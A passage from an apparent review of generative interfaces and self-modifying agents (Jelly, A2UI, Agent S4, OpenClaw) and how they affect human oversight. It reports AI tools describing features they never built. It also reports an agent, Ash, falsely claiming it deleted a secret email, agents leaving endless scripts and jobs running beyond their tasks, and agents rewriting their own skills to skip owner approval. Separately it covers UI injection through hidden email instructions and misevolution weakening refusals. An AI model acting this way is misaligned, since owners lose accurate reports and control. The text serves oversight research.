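| Expert's page | 35.3% | 50.0% | 14.7% |

The "experts" were freelance web developers, who earned $100 to $130 per page and typically spent three to five hours on each. They could use AI tools but couldn't ask what a vague prompt meant. Raters still preferred their pages more often than Google's. On a second set of 100 prompts, chosen by the researchers, raters preferred the experts' pages 55.5% of the time and Google's 30.0%.

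The 82.8% figure comes from raters who saw finished pages, so waiting time did not affect their choices. Generating a page often takes a minute or two, although people can start using a partly finished page in about half that time. A minute is a short wait for a travel plan but too long for a clock. The raters' preference might be weaker if they had to wait.

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with a system that plans more formally. Before writing any code, their model maps the screens and how users move between them. It also describes each component as a state machine, like the ones Rushby used to analyse an autopilot. A pop-up window, for example, is either open or closed.

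The model then writes several versions of the page. A language model scores them out of 100 against criteria it wrote for that request, and the next round starts from the best version. The process stops when a page scores at least 90 or after five rounds. An analyst could in principle search the state machines for surprises, as Rushby did. But Chen and colleagues used the state machines to guide the code, and if the code did not follow them, the analyst would learn little about the finished page.

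The researchers used 100 requests written by Claude 3.7 and recruited 428 people to compare the results, with three judging each pair. The generated interfaces beat Claude 3.7's text answers in 84% of comparisons and lost in 12%. They beat GPT-4o's text answers in 69% and lost in 30%. About a quarter of Claude's answers had originally included an interactive element or document, which the researchers removed so that they were comparing interfaces with text alone.

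The generated interface's lead over the chat answer was much smaller when people brought their own requests. In a separate study, 76 participants each supplied five things they would typically ask a chatbot. They preferred the generated interface for 50.8% of these requests and the chat answer for 41.1%. People's everyday questions may need an interface less often than the test requests did.

### Familiarity and errors

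Chen and colleagues also asked which interface was more "learnable", and raters chose the generated one over Claude's text by 84% to 10%. The raters were judging how easy it looked for a new user to start, and were not tested the next day on what they remembered. Findlater and McGrenere's participants, by contrast, used each menu hundreds of times.

*TaskArtisan* (2026) notes that systems of this kind typically treat a generated interface as a temporary solution for a single session. This makes repeated use hard to study.

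Neither study tested whether people could spot errors. Google's prototype instructions include an example request for a sightseeing jog of up to 10 kilometres from a hotel in Singapore, which should produce a map with one to three routes. A rater could like the map without noticing that a route was 14 kilometres long. A map might also make some errors easier to spot than a list of streets would, such as a route that crosses a harbour. Researchers could test this by putting the same mistakes in a generated page and a text answer, then counting how many people caught them in each.

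Attractive pages may make people less careful. In Chen and colleagues' study, 86.5% of raters' comments on credibility or professionalism favoured the generated interface, even though many raters accepted that both answers were reasonable. The researchers warn that a polished, tool-like appearance may make users overconfident in content that is wrong.

Bernstein (2026), in *The Interface of Theseus*, defends accepting the loss of familiarity. Bernstein expects software to become so cheap to produce that people will use an interface once and discard it. Someone choosing between two laptops might get a side-by-side simulation of their favourite game running on each. Bernstein concedes that people would have no chance to become familiar with such interfaces, and recalls that Microsoft abandoned its self-adjusting menus after users complained that they were unpredictable. But Bernstein argues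 that people will put up with a confusing interface if it is useful enough, as they did with the file-sharing program Napster.

The Napster comparison is weaker than it looks because Napster's users could open the same program each day and learn its quirks, whereas a user of disposable interfaces has to start again each time. This matters little for buying a laptop, which most people do every few years, but more for paying bills or approving expenses, where familiarity helps people notice anything unusual. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* similarly recommends traditional interfaces for core workflows and settings, and generated ones for exploring data and answering complex questions.

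### Descriptions that don't match the interface

Many tools that generate interfaces also write an explanation of the design, which might describe a three-column layout, readable colour contrast and tabs that work from the keyboard. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the generated interfaces match these explanations.

They gave 24 design tasks to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt, producing 120 interfaces. Eight tasks were mainly about organising information, eight about visual style and eight about function, such as booking a table at a restaurant. From each tool's explanation, the researchers extracted every promise specific enough to check. "I will add a dark mode toggle" counted, but "I will make the design user-friendly" did not. Two evaluators then looked for each promised feature and calculated a fidelity score:

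Fidelity = (features fully built + ½ × features partly built) ÷ features promised

The average was 0.75, so the tools fell about 25% short of what they described. The shortfall was 34% on functional tasks, 21% on organisation and 19% on style. Partial work earns half credit, so these shortfalls include work that was partly done as well as work that was missing entirely. A tool that fully builds two features and half-builds two others scores 0.75, the same as one that builds three and omits the fourth.

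The researchers also checked whether each interface met two design principles that the task implied but did not state. On functional tasks, these included showing what the system is doing, letting users stay in control, and preventing errors or helping people recover from them. With eight functional tasks, each tool had 16 chances to meet such a principle:

| Tool | Fidelity, all tasks | Fidelity, functional tasks | Functional principles met, out of 16 |
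|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Bolt | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Vercel v0 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Firebase Studio | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0 |

Together, the tools met nine of 80. These are the features people need for oversight.

Claude had the highest fidelity score but met only one functional principle. The fidelity score covers only the features in a tool's description of its interface, so an interface can match its description and still lack a cancel button that the description omits. An overseer who checked every described feature would not learn that the button was missing.

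The low scores are partly due to the test's design. The tools had to work without the code libraries that some of them normally use, which makes functional features harder to build. The prompts also only hinted at what users needed, and a person who explicitly asks for an undo button may well get one. Each tool attempted each task only once, so the differences between tools are less certain than the general pattern.

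A tool's explanation is weak evidence about its interface because the tool can write the explanation without checking the finished product, or even before writing the code. The most important errors are also the hardest to see. Anyone can see whether a page has three columns, but to find out whether a booking form handles an impossible date, someone has to enter one. Imteyaz and colleagues did not test whether users notice these errors, so the harm to oversight is an inference. Users can still treat the explanation as a list of things to test.

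### Jelly: a data model that users can inspect

Showing users the structure underneath a generated interface can make it easier to check. *Generative and Malleable User Interfaces with Generative and Evolving Task-Driven Data Model* (Cao, Jiang and Xia, 2025) describes Jelly, a prototype that shows users this structure. When a user types "I am hosting a dinner party", a language model first writes a data model, a structured description of the things involved and how they relate. In this data model, a party has guests and a menu, a menu has dishes, and a dish has ingredients. Fixed rules then turn each part into a familiar interface element, such as a calendar for a date.

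The data model also includes dependencies, which are rules for what happens when something changes. An "update" dependency recalculates a dish's calories when its ingredients change. A "validate" dependency rejects a hotel check-out date that comes before check-in.

Suppose the user adds, "Alice and I are both vegan." Jelly adds a dietary restrictions field for every guest, fills it in for the two vegans and flags the dishes they can't eat. The user can see the new fields in a panel called the Schema View. They can delete a field directly but have to ask Jelly to add or change one. Jelly also keeps a history of requests and manual edits, and clicking an earlier entry restores that version.

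In tests on 50 requests, evaluators judged about 94% of the fields to be necessary and expected, and 91.5% of the dependencies to describe a correct relationship. The other dependencies were wrong or redundant. Users may find these errors harder to spot than errors in the fields, because the Schema View shows the fields but not the dependencies. Cao and colleagues leave a visual display of the dependencies to future work.

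Eight people from one university used Jelly for two tasks of their choice. One asked Jelly to add daily weather to a travel plan, then checked the Schema View to confirm the change before looking at the generated screen. Three participants found the Schema View useful for understanding changes, while the other five relied mainly on the generated screen. Making the structure available therefore doesn't mean that most people will inspect it, though eight people are too few to estimate how many would.

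The version history may matter more in practice, because it lets users undo changes they didn't ask for. When one participant asked for guests' dietary restrictions, Jelly also removed the dishes that violated them. Cao and colleagues present this as anticipating the user's needs. The removal could equally annoy a host who meant to serve one meat dish to the other guests, but that host could go back to the earlier version.

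Jelly organises information but doesn't act on it. As *Software as Content* (2026) points out, it has no agent that keeps working on a task for the user. Restoring an earlier version of a menu is easy, but if the system also made bookings, restoring an earlier version of the booking page would not cancel a booking. Jelly's data came mostly from the language model, so the Schema View could show a sensible field containing a made-up recipe.

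### A2UI: a fixed catalogue of parts

Google's A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface) restricts what an agent can put on the screen. In *Introducing A2UI* (2025), Google describes how the agent sends a description of an interface, and the user's application builds it from a catalogue of approved components, such as cards, buttons and text fields. The agent can request any component in the catalogue but cannot send code.

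An A2UI message is structured text that might open a new area of the screen, name the catalogue it uses and list the components to display. According to A2UI's documentation, software checks each message against the catalogue. The application then draws its own version of each component, so a button from an outside agent looks and works like the application's other buttons.

A2UI protects against what Google Cloud calls UI injection. An attacker might hide instructions in an email that the agent reads, causing it to produce a malicious interface. If the agent writes code, as in Google's generative UI, that interface could include a harmful program. Applications usually limit this risk by running the code in an isolated frame, whereas A2UI gives the agent no way to send the program.

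The protection depends on what the application's developers put in the catalogue. They can register their own components, including one that displays an ordinary web page in a frame. According to A2UI's project page, developers are then responsible for securing it. A2UI was still changing in 2026, with version 0.9.1 in use and version 1.0 a release candidate.

A fixed catalogue may also make generated screens easier to learn, because a component such as a date picker works the same way each time even if the layout varies. Google's announcement does not report any test of this.

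Jelly's users can see and check how their own information is organised. With A2UI, the checking falls to developers, who decide in advance which components an agent may use, and users see only the finished screen.

### A payment confirmation

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an $84 electricity bill. The agent misreads a form and sets up a monthly payment of $84. Before paying, it asks the user to confirm.

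If the catalogue contains only general-purpose components, the agent might show the text "Pay $84 to Northside Power" with a button labelled "Confirm". The message passes the check because both components are in the catalogue. A2UI's basic text component displays whatever words the agent supplies, and nothing requires the agent to mention that the payment repeats. When the user presses the button, the application reports this to the agent, which sets up the monthly payment without the user knowing that they approved more than one.

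The developers could instead register a payment component with a cancel button that the agent cannot remove and required fields for the payee, the amount and how often the payment repeats. The application would then reject a message that left out the frequency. But this works only if the developers require the right fields. In A2UI's documentation, a sample component for a flight booking requires the flight number but not the fare, so an agent could leave out the price.

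Requiring a field also doesn't ensure that its value is true. The agent could write "once" in the frequency field for a recurring payment, and the application would accept it as valid. To prevent this, the application could fill in the component itself from the payment request awaiting approval. It would then have to carry out exactly that request when the user confirms. A2UI's catalogue does not do this on its own, so developers would have to connect the component to the payment system.

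| What could go wrong | General text and button | Payment component filled in by the agent | Payment component filled in from the actual request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a harmful program | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| The screen leaves out the monthly repeat | Possible | Prevented if the field is required | Prevented if the component shows it |
| The screen gives the wrong amount or frequency | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
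| The user confirms without reading | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The payment component helps only if the agent has to use it. If the catalogue also includes ordinary text and buttons, the agent can build its own confirmation screen, and that screen would pass the check. To prevent this, the payment system would have to refuse any request that the user had not confirmed through the payment component. That rule belongs in the harness, because a catalogue controls only what the agent can show.

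## Agent S4, an agent that builds its own tools

A catalogue of screen components limits what an agent can show its user, but not which tools it can use. Agashe and colleagues at the company Simular presented their Agent S4 in October 2026. It writes new tools automatically, including the mail-fetching tool described earlier.

The researchers argued that engineers can't write tools by hand fast enough to keep pace with new applications and models, and that badly matched tools waste effort. For example, an agent may open a terminal window, type a command one character at a time and read the result from a screenshot that shows only part of it. Agents that save their successful routines still have this problem, because a routine can only rearrange the actions the agent already had.

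### A folder of tools and notes

A new tool can change the requests an agent can make, the observations it gets back, or both. An agent editing a spreadsheet through the screen types into one cell at a time and checks the result in a screenshot. A spreadsheet tool might instead accept a block of cells and return the values that changed.

Agent S4 keeps its tools in a repository, a folder of Python code with notes on when and how to use it. People wrote the first version, called the seed, and every later version descends from it. The seed has 15 functions in about 550 lines. These functions do basic jobs such as taking a screenshot, clicking a point, listing the open windows and extracting the text of an Office file.

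Two agents use the folder. The task agent does the tasks. It can list the functions, read the documentation for one, call it or open its source code, and it can also write code of its own. The meta-agent rewrites the folder between rounds of tasks. Both run on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and neither the model nor the harness changes during the search. Agashe and colleagues state the goal as a formula:

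R* = arg max_R E[J(A, R, x)]

J(A, R, x) is the score that agent A can expect on task x with repository R, and E averages it over all the tasks of interest. R* is the repository with the highest average. The formula doesn't include how easy a tool is to understand, so a clear tool ranks above an obscure one only if it raises the agent's average score more.

### One generation

The main test of Agent S4 was OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 computer tasks. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task, according to the research group Epoch AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld. A task counts as fully solved only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and a partial score gives credit for partly completed tasks.

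Each search produced 30 new repositories, one at a time. Odd-numbered steps used mutation, in which the meta-agent revises one parent, and even-numbered steps used crossover, in which it combines two. Step 24 of one search went like this:

1. The program running the search chose two parents. For each, it drew two repositories at random and took the one with the higher validation score. It ended up with the repositories from steps 2 and 6, both much older than the latest version.
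2. The meta-agent received the code of both parents, the records of their attempts at 30 practice tasks, and a notebook of observations from earlier steps. It had two hours to work and a spare virtual machine in which to try out its code.
3. It wrote one new repository. Its instructions were to carry over what only one parent could do and, where the two overlapped, to pick whichever approach worked better.
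4. The program froze the new repository and had the task agent use it on the 30 practice tasks and on 15 validation tasks from the benchmark. It saved the practice records for later steps and kept the validation tasks, records and scores hidden from the meta-agent.
5. The new repository joined the others as a possible parent. It would have joined even with a poor score, although the search had barred the five weakest repositories from becoming parents after step 10.

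Hiding the validation tasks stops the meta-agent from writing tools that work only on the tasks used for selection. Other AI models wrote the practice tasks, which have no answer key. Each attempt carries a placeholder score of zero, which the meta-agent is instructed to ignore. It is also instructed not to treat an agent's claim of success as proof. It must work out from the record whether anything went wrong, much like a person reviewing an agent's log.

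With the repository from step 24, the task agent fully solved four of the 15 validation tasks, compared with one for the seed. Its partial score rose from 35.8% to 50.2%, the best in that search. Over all 108 tasks, the repository selected from that search fully solved no more tasks than the seed did, but its partial score was higher, at 51.1% against 44.9%.

### Where the higher scores came from

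A second search, in which the meta-agent had no spare machine, produced the headline result. With its best repository, the agent fully solved 21.3% of the tasks, 3.8 times as many as the same model working through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Most of that gain came before any AI had written a tool:

| Setup, all with Qwen3.8-27B | Fully solved | Tasks, out of 108 | Partial score | Cost per task |
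|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 5.56% | 6 | 20.69% | $1.39 |
| Harness that runs code, no repository | 15.74% | 17 | 44.93% | $1.36 |
| The same harness with the seed tools | 19.44% | 21 | 44.90% | $1.11 |
| The same harness with the evolved tools | 21.30% | 23 | 46.90% | $1.10 |

Of the 17 extra tasks, 11 came with the change of harness, four with the tools that people wrote and two with the tools that the meta-agent wrote. The change of harness replaced the whole harness as well as letting the agent run code, so running code may not account for all 11.

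The evolved repository solved only two more tasks than the seed, but the two often succeeded on different tasks. Both solved 11, the seed alone solved another ten, and the evolved repository alone solved another 12. If a coin toss had decided which repository solved each of those 22 tasks, a gap of two or more would have occurred over 80% of the time. The evolved repository still solved 11 of the seed's 21 tasks, which gives it about 0.52 on the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues proposed for model updates. Some of the ten losses may be chance, because results on long tasks vary a good deal from run to run. Still, a user who had learned which tasks the agent could finish would have had to relearn much of it.

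Agashe and colleagues point out that the small model with evolved tools fully solved 21.3% of tasks, slightly more than the larger Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6%, at 1.5% of the cost. But Opus was working through screenshots, and the cost excludes building the tools. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) gives higher scores on the same benchmark, 23.14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 28.25% for Sai, Simular's commercial agent.

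### New functions under old names

The folder can grow quickly even when scores rise slowly. Agashe and colleagues ran a separate search on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of 169 tasks in six scientific programs. The seed repository had 15 functions, and the selected one had 64. The additions included commands for a molecule viewer and a calculator tool that evaluates many expressions in one call. The agent solved 99 tasks, up from 93. The largest gain was in the algebra program KAlgebra, where the success rate rose from 48% to 68%.

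Luck also affects validation scores. Two early repositories each scored 73.3% on their first validation run, but their averages fell to 60.0% and 66.7% after a second run. The researchers therefore retested the leading repositories every five steps.

The meta-agent mostly extended existing tools. Across the 30 repositories in the search that produced the 21.3% result, it added four new interfaces and 127 extensions to interfaces. For example, the seed's browser tool could list Chrome's tabs, identify the active one and open an address. Later versions of the tool could run code inside a page where the user had logged in and send requests to the website from there.

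Someone who knew the seed's browser tool as the one that opens tabs would badly underestimate what the later version can do. Claude Code's verbose mode caused a similar problem when its meaning changed under the same name. The new browser functions, by contrast, have their own names, so a person who reads the full list can find them, but someone who approved "the browser tool" once, months earlier, would have no reason to look.

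### Filing an expense claim

One OSWorld task requires an agent to gather receipts and matching card charges for an expense claim. Agashe and colleagues compare how two agents collected the evidence. One worked through the screen, and the other had a repository evolved by Agent S4:

| Job | Agent working through the screen | Agent with evolved tools |
|---|---|---|
| Find the receipts | Opens emails one by one, going back to the inbox each time | Gets the listed emails as data through the logged-in tab |
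| Download the attachments | Clicks "Keep" five times when Chrome blocks files as insecure | Fetches three files with curl, a standard command-line program |
| Read them | Twice opens an invoice before it has finished downloading | Extracts the text with another standard program |
| Find a $500 conference charge | Scrolls the card account eight times and clicks "Load more" four times | Requests the bank records through the same browser tool |

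The first agent needed about 90 steps for this, from step 21 to step 111. The second had the emails by step 19 and was looking through the card charges by step 47.

A person can follow the first agent without technical knowledge. They see which email is open and which charge the agent stops at, so if it opened a personal receipt by mistake, they could notice and take over the mouse. With the second agent, the mailbox might stay on the same page throughout. The person would have to read a log of code and returned text, in which the whole inbox appears at once.

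The loss of Chrome's warnings is less obvious. They are meant to make a person think before keeping a file, but they don't appear when curl downloads it. In this case they protected nobody, since the first agent clicked through all five, but someone watching could at least have asked why the warnings appeared.

Suppose the card account contained two $500 charges and the agent picked the wrong one. On screen, the second charge might be visible a few lines away or hidden until someone clicked "Load more". The data version could return every charge, so anyone who searched the log could easily find the second one, but someone watching only the screen could not.

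Evolution explains only part of this difference. The second agent ran in a harness that accepts code, so it could have used curl without the meta-agent's help. Engineers chose that harness, and switching to it probably hid more than the evolved tools did.

Agents with better tools don't always take fewer steps. Over all 108 tasks, the average number of calls barely changed, from 163 with the seed tools to 162 with the evolved tools. On the 11 tasks that the agent solved with both sets of tools, the average rose from 88 to 103. The evolved tools did reduce calls in a photo-delivery task that the researchers selected as an example. With the seed tools, the agent made 299 calls, 68 of which returned images. With the evolved tools, it made 167 calls, 14 of which returned images, and finished in 51 minutes instead of 97 with twice the score.

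### Can a watcher learn more from data than from clicks?

Clicks are easy to see but often hard to interpret. When the agent with the seed tools tried to submit a paper review, two clicks meant to close pop-ups opened a software store instead. Someone watching would see something odd but not know whether it mattered. Agents limited to the screen also write programs through it. Agashe and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, file and similar operations, even though it had to type them through the desktop. Anyone watching it already had to read code, and the desktop made that less convenient.

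A good tool can return a clearer account of what happened than a screenshot. When asked to settle the suggested edits in a news article, the agent with the seed tools edited the document's underlying code by hand. Another agent used an evolved tool to accept eight edits and reject six in one call, and the tool returned both totals and the number of edits still open. An editor could check those totals in seconds, but would still need to read the text to know whether the agent had accepted the right eight.

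Working with data also prevents some errors that would otherwise need catching. In a vaccine-booking task that Simular describes, the patient's name was Jeniffer. GPT-5.6 Sol read the name from the screen and typed "Jennifer" into the forms four times. Sai stored the name once and reused it. The wrong spelling stayed visible, including on the confirmation page, but only a very attentive person would have spotted it. Simular chose this example to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often either kind of error occurs.

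The best argument for permanent tools is that someone can review them. An agent without a suitable tool writes new code for each job and then throws it away. In the photo-delivery task, the agent with the seed tools had to build and debug its own browser connection, while the evolved repository already contained one. A programmer could read the repository's connection code once and recognise it in every later log. The meta-agent is also instructed to provide clear names and documentation, though the purpose is to help other agents find the functions.

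That argument depends on a programmer reading the code. Many users can't read code and would have to rely on the documentation, which the meta-agent also wrote. Imteyaz and colleagues found that tools that generate screens often describe features they haven't fully built, and the meta-agent's documentation could be wrong in the same way. A mistake in a shared tool also affects every task that uses it, whereas a stray click usually affects only one.

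### How new users coped with unfamiliar tools

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. During an hour-long video call, each participant thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers had checked beforehand that these tasks were simple enough for the agents to do.

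In the slide task, the agents often wrote code when participants expected them to use a slide program. One participant said of Manus, "I wasn't expecting it to make the slides all in HTML!" HTML is the language of web pages. When Operator did something similar, another participant felt left out of the process and became pessimistic about the result. Shome and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar tools inhibit oversight and control.

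The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on what a few people said. The researchers did not count the errors that participants missed because of an unfamiliar tool, or compare the same task done with a familiar one. Someone surprised by a method can still judge the finished slides. On a standard usability questionnaire, people who made slides with Manus rated it 90.6 out of 100 on average, the highest score for any pairing of agent and task. They may have followed the work well enough, or liked the slides too much to care how Manus made them. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations, just as people's feeling of control over a toolbar was little indication of whether they could predict it.

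Participants also had trouble overseeing work that was visible to them. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't notice that anything had failed. Some blamed their own computer's settings. When Operator prompted one participant to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought they were supposed to make the slides.

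Logs were not much better. Manus printed a detailed record of its actions, but users of both agents found that the important steps were hard to spot among the routine ones. One participant wondered whether hiding the log would make the agent faster. A log of Agent S4's data requests would have the same problem unless something picked out the few entries a user needs to check.

The participants had no old habits to unlearn, so the study shows what happens when users lack a mental model, not when their model goes out of date. Agent S4 could put experienced users in a similar position, because someone who has learned what 15 functions do might then receive a version with 64.

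### Fixed permissions, frozen tools and a family tree

Agent S4 has several limits that could help an overseer, although Agashe and colleagues introduced them mainly to make the experiments fair. The meta-agent may edit only the repository and its own notebook, so it can't give the task agent new permissions. An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), modified its own coding agent and kept an archive of alternative versions. Agent S4 also keeps an archive, but it doesn't modify the program that runs the agent.

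A fixed harness protects users only to the extent that its permissions restrict the agent. In these experiments, the task agent could run Python and shell code in a virtual machine, which the researchers shut down after each OSWorld task. Shutting down the machine contains the damage in a test, but it would not recall an email that an agent had sent from somebody's real account.

The line between tools and harness is also a little blurred. The meta-agent is allowed to edit a file of settings for shortening the task agent's context, a job that the paper's definitions assign to the harness. These settings determine how much of a long session stays in its original words. Changing them could make an agent forgetful without adding or removing a tool. A bug in Claude Code made the agent forgetful without any change to its tools when it kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

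The repository doesn't change while the agent works on a task, and any temporary code it writes disappears afterwards. The agent therefore can't gain a lasting new ability mid-task, and whatever someone learns about its tools at the start remains true until the end. This is an advantage over an autopilot that changes mode during a climb.

Each version also has a record of its parents. If a function turned out to read private messages, an investigator could trace it to the step that introduced it and look up the practice records the meta-agent had studied. The notebook might explain why the meta-agent wrote the function, but the meta-agent wrote that explanation too, so the investigator would want to check the explanation against the code.

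Agashe and colleagues did not test human monitoring in their main experiments or appendices, so their results don't show how well people can supervise such an agent. They deliberately kept people out of the process. Every practice task ends with the words "Do not ask user any follow-up questions", and the meta-agent is also instructed to finish without asking any. No person has to approve a new repository before the task agent uses it.

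A company could add an approval step fairly easily, because each version is a fixed set of files that an engineer can compare with its parent versions before release. This would be harder with a personal agent such as OpenClaw, which can rewrite its own skills, because on a private computer the owner may be the only reviewer.

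## OpenClaw, a personal agent that can rewrite its skills and settings

OpenClaw is an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. It runs on the owner's computer, takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord, and can manage calendars, answer email and run commands. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, according to the article *Agents Unleashed*. Unlike Agent S4, whose tools stay fixed while it works on a task, an OpenClaw agent can change itself during a conversation.

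### What the agent can change

Much of what sets one OpenClaw agent apart from another is stored in plain text files, which *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes. One file holds operating instructions, another holds the agent's personality and limits, and others hold facts about the owner and long-term memories. OpenClaw gives the model most of these files on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. If the agent can use the computer's command line, it can also install software and change the settings of other programs.

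Skills are folders of instructions for particular jobs, such as chasing unpaid invoices, and may include scripts. A skill doesn't give the agent new permissions. But on a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default reach all the owner's files, passwords and services, so new instructions can greatly change what it does with the permissions it already has.

Two skills can have the same name. According to OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation, the agent then uses whichever comes from the folder that ranks higher. An unofficial guide, *Skill Workshop*, adds where the agent's own skills ranked in a release from October 2026:

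1. Skills in the agent's workspace, the folder it works from
2. Skills for a project in that workspace
3. The owner's personal skills
4. Skills that all agents on the computer share
5. Skills the agent wrote for itself
6. Skills that come with OpenClaw
7. Skills in any extra folders the owner has added

Suppose OpenClaw included a "late-invoices" skill with instructions to draft reminders and show them to the owner before sending them. The owner approves every draft for a month. The agent then writes its own "late-invoices" skill, which sends reminders for amounts under $100 without approval. When the owner next types "Chase the late invoices" in WhatsApp, the chat window looks the same, but some emails go out without the owner seeing them. The original skill is still in its folder, unchanged, so an owner who checked it would read instructions the agent no longer follows.

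The owner could prevent this by putting a "late-invoices" skill in one of the top four folders. This would have worked less well in earlier versions, which saved the agent's own skills in the workspace, at the top of the order. The fix works only if the agent doesn't change the owner's file, and an agent with free access to its workspace can edit files there.

### Automatic changes and drafts

Skill Workshop is the part of OpenClaw that manages self-written skills. Its developers have changed their minds several times about whether owners should approve these skills before they are used. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* describes an earlier version that was experimental and off by default. In a June 2026 post, OpenClaw argued for a review step because a skill "changes future behavior", so a bad skill can affect all later work of that kind, unlike a bad answer, which does its damage once.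 New skills therefore began as inactive drafts.

According to the unofficial guide, by version 2026.10.4 the agent's default was to edit its skills without asking, and these edits left no earlier copy to restore. The next test release removed drafts, but it saved the previous version before every change and added an undo command. The upgrade's repair tool also turned off self-learning for owners who had chosen to review changes, without notifying them. This was cautious, but an owner might have wondered why the agent had stopped learning.

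The current documentation, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, keeps the undo command and offers drafts again as an option:

| | Automatic mode (default) | Propose mode |
|---|---|---|
| A background review finds something worth saving | The skill changes at once | The review saves a draft |
| Daily tidying of old and overlong skills | On | Off |
| Notice to the owner | A line in the control panel; chat messages are off by default | None |
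| The owner does nothing | The change stays | The skill stays as it was |

In automatic mode, OpenClaw records who changed which skill, when and why, and keeps the last ten versions of each skill. An owner can reverse a change by saying "undo" in the chat. But an owner who uses the agent only through WhatsApp won't see the control panel's notice of the change, so they have no reason to undo it.

The daily tidying can also surprise people. OpenClaw archives any self-written skill that has gone unused for 30 days, so a procedure for quarterly tax returns could disappear between one return and the next. The owner can restore it, but has to notice first. OpenClaw also shortens one overlong skill a day. A second call to a model compares the old and new versions rule by rule. If the comparison finds a lost or weakened rule, OpenClaw tries once to repair the new version, and drops the change if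 the comparison still finds a problem. This check is sensible, but no person takes part in it.

Propose mode lets the owner refuse a change before it takes effect, and its default is safer because an ignored draft does nothing. Once 50 drafts are waiting for an agent, the reviews save no more. The owner can compare each draft with the current skill line by line, or ask the agent to read all the drafts and recommend which to keep. The second option is quicker, but the agent is then judging its own proposals. Owners may also get used to approving drafts without reading them.

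### The Bau Lab agents

Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, has published two rather different accounts of OpenClaw agents that maintain themselves. One, the web page *OpenClaw AI Agents*, describes agents that installed and configured an email program without being told how, then wrote down how it worked. When a restart removed some files their browser needed, they identified the missing files, reinstalled them and wrote a start-up script to prevent the problem. They also repaired a crashed email connection at 3 a.m. without being asked.

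In the lab's less flattering paper, Shapira and colleagues write that setting up email took significant human help. One agent, Ash, couldn't register for an account, and the researchers got its email working with help from Cursor, a separate AI coding assistant. They installed other software by hand, and found that reliable self-configuration "was the exception rather than the norm". They also mention that one agent set up an email service by itself over several hours, so the paper and the web page may partly describe different agents. The paper is the better guide to how much help the agents needed, because the web page lists "a website about itself" among the things they had built and so may be partly their own work.

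For the study, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make six agents fail. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command and edit any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions.

Some lasting changes came from ordinary-looking requests. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and check whether the file went out of date. Ash started two scripts that would run forever, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running. In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second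 agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other. They continued for at least nine days. In that time they wrote a new skill for coordinating their work, and Flux scheduled a job with no end date to check for messages.

Owners also could not rely on what the agents reported. To delete a confidential email, the agent Ash wiped its own email set-up and said the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the email software.

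The researchers were looking for failures, so the study shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. The agents also changed themselves less than one might expect. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and even agents told to act independently tended to ask for detailed directions.

### Misevolution

An agent can change for the worse without anyone trying to mislead it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's attempts to improve itself cause harm that nobody intended. The paper covers agents that retrain their own models, save memories, build tools or reorganise their steps. OpenClaw's changes are closest to saving memories and building tools.

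In one memory experiment, leading models received a new request along with records of past conversations, including users' ratings. A customer-service agent might see that refunds had earned high ratings and offer one to a customer who hadn't asked. In a medical case, the agent told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths. Across 40 such cases, the models gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the records. Telling them to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the rate to 51.4%.

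The researchers wrote those records themselves, so the percentages measure how models respond to a misleading history, not how often one arises. A second test let the history build up through 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The agent's behaviour stayed about as safe as before until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A shop owner who had watched the first 50 rounds would have had good reason to trust the agent, but that trust would soon have been misplaced.

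Memories of harmless work can also weaken an agent's refusals. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. When shown these strategies, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before it collected them.

In the tool tests, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool. The second contained a security risk, such as an archive that could overwrite files outside its folder. Averaged over eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. (The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the figure for the worst model, GPT-4o.) About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, so a person who reviewed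 only the tool's code would have found nothing wrong.

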